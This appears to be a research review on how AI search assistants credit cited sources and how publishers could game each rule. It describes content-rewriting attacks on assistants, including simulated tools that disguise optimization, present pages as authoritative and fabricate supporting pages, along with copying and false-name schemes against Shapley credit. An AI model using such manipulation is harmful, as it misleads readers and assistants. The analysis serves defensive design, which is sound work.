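An operator has to choose a citation rule before anyone knows how writers will respond. A useful way to test a rule is to ask what a writer who only wants credit would do under it, whether that would benefit readers, and whether the assistant would then have to change the rule. Most of the evidence comes from proofs, simulations and argument, because operators rarely say which rules they use.

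### Site reputation

A reputation takes years to build, so an assistant that favours well-regarded sites can ignore most new spam without reading it. But a site with a good reputation can profit from it without doing better work. A magazine might add a section of thin headphone reviews, or rent the section to a company that writes them. Both practices have appeared in ordinary search, and Google now has a policy against renting out sections in this way.

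A magazine profits from renting out a section of its site if the rent it collects before the assistant notices is worth more than the standing it loses afterwards. The rule therefore holds up only if the assistant can lower a site's standing quickly, and can do so for one section without also penalizing the magazine's reporters.

A small laboratory that needs citations to become known can't get them until it is known, so it too might spend on publicity instead of testing. These are arguments about incentives, not measured effects.

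Judging a page's authority from its text would be even riskier, because it would encourage writers to invent sources. Xu and colleagues categorized what an automated tool had added to pages and found that most of its appeals to authority were claims that could not be verified from the original.

### Agreement among sources

If five sites report the same battery life, the figure is more credible than if one does, provided that all five tested it. But if an assistant prefers figures that several sites agree on, a writer can benefit by copying the figure without testing it. The rule can also favour a wrong figure over a correct one. If a manufacturer advertises 40 hours, twenty shops repeat it and a laboratory measures 31, counting sources favours the advertised figure.

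*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) models authors who decide whether to make the effort to check their facts, and then whether to report honestly, exaggerate, leave things out or lie. The proposed mechanism judges each document on claims taken only from the other documents, which removes one way to cheat because authors can't choose the claims used to judge their own work. But a fact that only one laboratory has measured doesn't appear in anyone else's document, so the laboratory gets no credit for it. And if the other documents all repeat a press release, the mechanism judges the remaining document on the press release's claims.

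An assistant could try to count copies only once, but *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no method can always tell copying from independent agreement from the reports alone. Two laboratories might publish the same sentence after separate tests, and twenty differently worded articles might all derive from one press release. To reward agreement safely, an assistant needs to know where each claim came from, which writers who copy have an incentive to hide.

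### Credit to the first publisher

Crediting whoever published a fact first protects original reporting from rivals who copy it minutes later. But it also rewards speed, so a site might publish an unchecked figure to claim it early, or put up a nearly empty page and fill it in afterwards. A laboratory that repeats a test and corrects the figure would get no credit unless the rule treats a correction as a new fact.

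The rule also needs reliable dates. Writers can change the date on a page, and using the date a crawler first fetched the page favours sites that crawlers visit often.

Mobius and colleagues propose paying publishers for each fact or piece of commentary in an answer, with adjustable rewards for speed and for how completely a publisher covered the material. At one end of the range, every publisher that carried the information gets an equal share. When they compared the pieces in answers with a local index of articles, 86% appeared in only one of the retrieved sources. In that comparison, each publisher's share varied by no more than one percentage point across the payment rules they tried.

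So the choice of citation rule may often matter little when an assistant draws on a limited set of publishers. It would matter more on the open web, where an index includes more copies, and even more if the rule encouraged copying. The test used existing articles, so it doesn't show how publishers would respond to the rule.

### Hidden and changing rules

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) argue in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* that secrecy deters publishers from gaming AI assistants. Assistants don't disclose how they retrieve pages, and they blend sources into a summary instead of ranking them, so publishers find it hard to see what worked. The paper acknowledges that publishers could still shape their content to get retrieved.

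The ranking contests suggest that keeping a ranking rule secret changes how people game it more than it stops them. Students who didn't know the rule copied whatever ranked first, and AI agents that learned only from past rankings became much better at winning. An assistant shows its citations, so writers can copy the cited pages too. Secrecy also leaves honest writers unsure what to improve.

Frequent changes to a citation rule make it harder to learn, but they discourage slow, expensive work more than quick edits. Suppose a set of headphone tests costs $6,000 and brings in $1,000 a month for as long as the rule rewards tests. The tests take six months to pay for themselves, while a $50 rewrite that brings in $100 a month takes two weeks. If the operator changes the rule every three months, only the rewrite is worthwhile. This fits the history of search and social media, where publishers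 changed their wording sooner than they changed what they commissioned.

### Penalties for suspected manipulation

In Xu and colleagues' five-round simulation, the assistant has five candidate pages for each question. A tool called AutoGEO receives the assistant's latest defence and then rewrites some of the pages, but the assistant has to infer the tool's instructions from the changes. The assistant then labels pages that fit the pattern it has inferred, moves them down the list and passes a warning to the model that writes the answer.

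On shopping questions, the warning soon stopped working and the pages got worse. At first the tool mainly added headings and bullet points, but by the third round it was presenting pages as authentic sources and making them look less optimized. Answers based on the altered pages also scored lower than answers based on the unaltered ones.

The harm to answers was small, however, and most of it was present from the start. Between the first and fifth rounds, the average score for clarity barely changed, from 0.551 to 0.549, and the score for depth rose from 0.503 to 0.513. The simulation therefore gives stronger evidence of a decline in the pages than of a decline in the answers readers received.

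Xu and colleagues explain why an assistant might not respond with a tougher penalty. In their model, a page's chance of citation rises with its quality and falls with its apparent manipulation. For small changes, the penalty that serves the assistant best has the form

penalty = (B − Cρ) / D, or 0 if this is negative

B measures how much visibility the penalty takes from rewritten pages, C measures the harm from wrongly demoting good pages, and D makes very strong penalties unattractive. The correlation between quality and apparent manipulation is ρ. If B is 1 and C and D are both 2, the best penalty is 0.5 when ρ is 0, 0.25 when ρ is 0.25, and 0 when ρ is 0.5 or more.

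Careful and manipulative writers both use statistics, headings and quotations, so some correlation is likely. Writers can also raise this correlation by choosing which pages to rewrite. Good pages often already have the most citations, which can make them the most profitable to rewrite.

Xu and colleagues also tested two blunter defences. One removed suspicious pages, including those whose original content was good. The other filtered out 24 phrases typical of GEO, such as "expert-curated", and had almost no effect. Writers can get around such a filter by using different phrases.

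### Rewards for checkable facts

A penalty discourages writers from doing certain things but doesn't reward useful work. Xu and colleagues therefore combine it with credit for facts. A language model compares the old and new versions of a page and counts the facts that the new version makes more prominent and the old version supports. Each fact earns credit up to a limit, and the assistant subtracts the total from the page's suspicion score. It then moves pages with lower scores up the list.

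In one example, a rewritten page about earbuds highlights the eight-hour battery life, the sweat resistance and the weight of each bud. The original page supports all three facts, so the rewrite gets credit for each. Phrases such as "expert-recommended" and "industry-leading" earn no credit and can raise the page's suspicion score.

The table shows results for shopping questions after five rounds, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writing the answers.

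| Defence | Visibility the defence removed | Final visibility compared with before rewriting | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2.7% | −2.0% | 0.7 |
| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% | −0.6 |
| Filtering phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% | −1.0 |
| Warning plus credit for facts | 14.4% | +2.2% | 16.6 |

The combined score is the sum of the other two columns. Across three sets of questions and three answering models, credit for facts beat the best alternative by an average of 12.1 points, with a range of 2.2 to 24.1.

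This score is a poor measure of how much readers benefit, because it can be high only if rewriting a page would raise its visibility when there is no defence. The figures in the table imply that, without a defence, rewriting would have raised visibility by about 19% in the runs with credit for facts, but by less than 1% in the runs with only a warning. If the assistant had allowed the 19% gain, the combined score would have been about 19, higher than the 16.6 it got by intervening.

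Direct ratings of quality are more informative and show smaller gains. A language model gave the rewritten pages an average score of 0.760 with credit for facts and 0.724 with only a warning. The answers scored 0.520 with the credit, 0.506 with the warning, and 0.515 with each of the two blunter defences. The credit for facts therefore seems to have improved the pages somewhat and the answers only slightly.

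The rule still worked when Xu and colleagues told the rewriting tool exactly how the credit worked. The combined score fell but stayed far above the score for the warning. A writer who knows the rule can still gain by bringing supported facts forward, which also makes the text more useful to the assistant. Writers could also repeat facts or split one fact into several, and the limit on credit only partly prevents this.

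The evidence used to check claims matters as much as the reward. In another test, the tool created a separate page to support its invented claims. When the assistant checked the rewrites against that page instead of the original, it missed a substantial share of the fabrications. *GroundedGEO* (2026) argues that a reward for looking well supported always favours fabrication, because a fabricator can supply whatever details the question calls for. It proposes checking claims against a separate set of evidence before ranking pages.

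Both checks have trouble with new information. Xu and colleagues' method credits only facts found in an earlier version of the page, so a new page gets no credit, and neither do ten new measurements that a laboratory adds to an old page. The method therefore rewards presenting existing facts more clearly more than it rewards discovering new ones. It can also credit an error that was already on the page. In *GroundedGEO*, "unsupported" means only that the chosen evidence doesn't support a claim, which may be true of any original finding.

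An operator could discourage writers from inventing tests by repeating a random sample of new ones. Suppose a writer saves $500 by inventing a test, and the operator checks one claim in fifty. Inventing the test is then worthwhile unless getting caught costs the writer more than $25,000. A site with a valuable reputation could lose that much, but a throwaway site couldn't, so random checks would work best alongside some record of each site's past behaviour.

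### Credit by contribution

An assistant could instead credit each page for what it contributes to the answer. The standard method is the Shapley value, which averages a page's contribution over every order in which the pages could be added. If two pages each contain the whole answer, the first one added contributes everything and the second contributes nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

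The exact calculation is expensive. Ye and Yoganarasimhan applied it to Amazon reviews, using eight reviews for each question. Eight reviews form 255 possible groups, and a model had to write and rate a summary for each group, which cost about $1.30 per question. A service with 400 million questions a month would pay $520 million a month, or about $8.3 million with a cheaper model.

The results are intuitive. For a question about the quality of a game controller, the most valuable review compared the controller with a faulty one from another seller, while the least valuable mainly praised the fast shipping.

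*MAXSHAPLEY* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) avoids testing every group of pages. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and scores how well each page supports each point. The value of any group of pages on a point is the score of its best page. If three pages support a claim about battery life with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, all three share the first 0.3 equally, the two stronger pages split the next 0.3, and the strongest page gets the rest. Their credit is 0.55, 0.25 and 0.10, which adds up to 0.9. Repeating this for every key point gives exact Shapley values for this measure of an answer's worth, and requires only simple arithmetic once the pages are scored.

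Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions with six candidate pages each. On one set of questions, the pages that received the most credit closely matched those human annotators considered relevant (an overlap of 0.88 out of 1). MaxShapley used 5.4% as much model text as the full calculation. A common approximation needed about fifteen times as much text as MaxShapley to reach similar quality. On a messier set of web passages, MaxShapley's rankings agreed only moderately with the full calculation.

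The full calculation is also an imperfect standard. The model that judged whole answers gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that a person would consider equivalent. Scoring support for one point at a time is probably more stable.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduce the computation differently, with a method called cluster Shapley. It groups reviews with similar meanings, calculates the credit for each group and divides that credit equally among the group's members. In the controller example, two reviews that praised the low price without describing the controller's quality formed one group. Each received a credit of 0.58, close to the exact values of 0.59 and 0.53.

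| Method | Average error | Average percentage error | Cost compared with the exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | 0.33 | 158% | Almost nothing |
| Credit by relevance | 0.34 | 32% | Almost nothing |
| Cluster Shapley, broad groups | 0.23 | 26% | 2% |
| Cluster Shapley, narrow groups | 0.09 | 12% | 60% |

The average exact value was 1.08. Equal credit looks far worse than credit by relevance in percentage terms, but their average errors are almost the same, because percentages magnify mistakes on reviews with very low values. These errors measure distance from the Shapley value, which is one of several definitions of fairness.

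Neither team tested how writers would respond. Credit by contribution should encourage useful specialization, since a page gets more credit for a point that no other page supports. But this also rewards fabrication. Under MaxShapley, three pages that correctly report the same measurement share the credit for it, while a page with an invented figure gets all the credit for it if the figure reaches the answer. MaxShapley checks whether a page supports the answer, not whether the answer is true or whether the assistant used the page. It would need a separate fact check to avoid rewarding fabrication.

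### Copies and hidden owners

Copying is a simpler way to exploit the Shapley value. Suppose A and B each own a page with the whole answer, so each gets half the credit. A then publishes a copy on another site. Each of the three identical pages now gets a third, so A gets two thirds, although readers have gained nothing. With nine copies, A would get ten elevenths. The example comes from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), which studies how to pay people who sell data.

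Cluster Shapley doesn't prevent this. It puts all three pages in one group but then divides the credit by page, so A still gets two thirds. To restore the equal split, the assistant has to group each owner's duplicates first and treat each owner as one participant.

| Rule | A's credit, before and after copying | B's credit, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, MaxShapley or cluster Shapley | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.33 |
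| Banzhaf value | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.25 |
| Shapley value with a similarity penalty | 0.18 to 0.09 | 0.18 to 0.05 |
| Shapley value with each owner's copies grouped | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 |

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that copying a source once never lowers its owner's total Shapley value and can raise it. The proof assumes that a source adds less when other sources are already present, and that a copy adds nothing new. MaxShapley's measure meets these conditions when the support scores stay the same. Copying can raise the total because one of the two copies is likely to arrive early, when there is more value left to add.

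The Banzhaf value averages what a source adds over every group of other sources, rather than every order. Han and colleagues prove that an owner's total stays the same after one copy, and that further copies don't raise it. But Banzhaf credits needn't add up to the value of the answer. In the example, their sum falls from 1 to 0.75. If the assistant scaled them up to match the full value, A would get two thirds again.

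*A Marketplace for Data* instead reduces a source's credit when it resembles others. Copying then lowers A's own credit, so A has no direct reason to do it. But B loses even more, and a company might accept a small loss to take credit from a competitor. The penalty also lowers the credit of laboratories that independently reach the same result.

The paper proves that no rule can both distribute the full value and prevent gains from copying if the assistant doesn't know who owns each source. For example, the assistant can't tell whether three identical pages have two owners or three. If there are three owners, an equal split between the pages is fair, but if one owner has two of the pages, that split rewards copying.

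*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) changes how the market values data, not how it divides the total. In a test with two parties, one copied its images of handwritten digits up to four times. Its total credit rose with each copy under the ordinary Shapley method, but the two parties' totals stayed equal under the new measure.

Rewarding agreement between sources gives writers more reason to copy. Patel and colleagues describe a version of their method that adds value when more than one source supports a point, and they warn that copies could distort its results. If each extra source adds half as much as the first, A and B start with 0.75 each. After A makes a copy, A's total rises to 1.33 and B's falls to 0.67. That is a 78% gain for A, compared with 33% under the basic rule.

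Grouping works only as well as the assistant's knowledge of who owns what. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) tested what happens when an owner of training data pretends to be three people. The table shows the owner's credit as a multiple of what an honest owner would get.

| What the owner does | Shapley value | Near-identical items grouped | True owners known |
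|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the data among three names | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Also makes near-identical copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Grouping near-identical items stopped the owner from gaining by copying its data, but it could still gain by splitting the data among several names. A headphone maker could similarly spread its material over three sites that look independent. A scheme that pays publishers can at least require each one to prove its identity. A publisher doesn't need a bank account to be cited, so hidden ownership is harder to prevent when credit is the only reward.

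### Whether the operator follows its own rule

A credit rule can also fail because of the AI company's incentives. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) shows that paying authors according to their measured contribution can reward AI companies for paying authors less. A company can reduce these payments without breaking the rules, altering authors' work or knowing exactly how the scheme measures contributions.

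An operator that had to pay a laboratory for its measurements might prefer to cite a free page that repeats them. Readers would see the same figures, but the laboratory would lose its income and might stop testing.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest setting aside a fixed share of revenue for sources, which would remove one reason to do this. The rule would then determine how the operator divides the money, but not how much it pays in total. ProRata.AI, which runs an AI search service, shares half its revenue with sources, though it hasn't published the details of how it divides the money. An operator that owns some of the sources could still favour them, as Google could with YouTube.

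### The rules compared

In the table, "proved" means researchers derived the result from a model's assumptions, "simulated" means it appeared in computer experiments, and "argued" means it follows from incentives but hasn't been tested directly. The last three rows cover the ways of dividing credit that Dekel and colleagues studied in their game model.

| Rule | Writers' likely response | Evidence | Main weakness |
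|---|---|---|---|
| Site reputation | Rent out a trusted site or buy publicity | Argued | Protects established sites |
| Agreement among sources | Copy or paraphrase common claims | Response argued; difficulty of spotting copies proved | Can punish a correct result that only one site reports |
| Credit to the first publisher | Publish sooner and check less | Argued | Needs reliable dates |
| Hidden rule | Copy pages that get cited | Argued; ranking contests show copying | Honest writers don't know what to improve |
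| Frequently changed rule | Prefer quick edits to long projects | Argued | Discourages costly research |
| Penalty for manipulation | Disguise the edits | Simulated; weakening proved for small changes | Also hurts good pages with similar features |
| Reward for checkable facts | Make supported facts more prominent | Simulated; benefit proved for small rewards | Needs an earlier version and an AI judge, and ignores new facts |
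| Credit by contribution | Add unique claims, true or false, and publish copies | Gain from copying proved; response to fact-checking gap argued | Doesn't check whether claims are true |
| Credit by contribution, with each owner's copies grouped | Hide ownership | Simulated on training data | Needs to know who owns each site |
| Winner-takes-all credit | Keep overtaking rivals | Endless rewriting proved possible | Unstable, and costly for publishers |
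| Linear credit | Make modest edits and then stop | Stability proved if the answer uses every page | Gives writers little reason to improve relevance when there are many of them |
| Softmax credit | Usually settle, but sometimes cycle | Usual outcome simulated; cycles proved possible | No general guarantee of stability |
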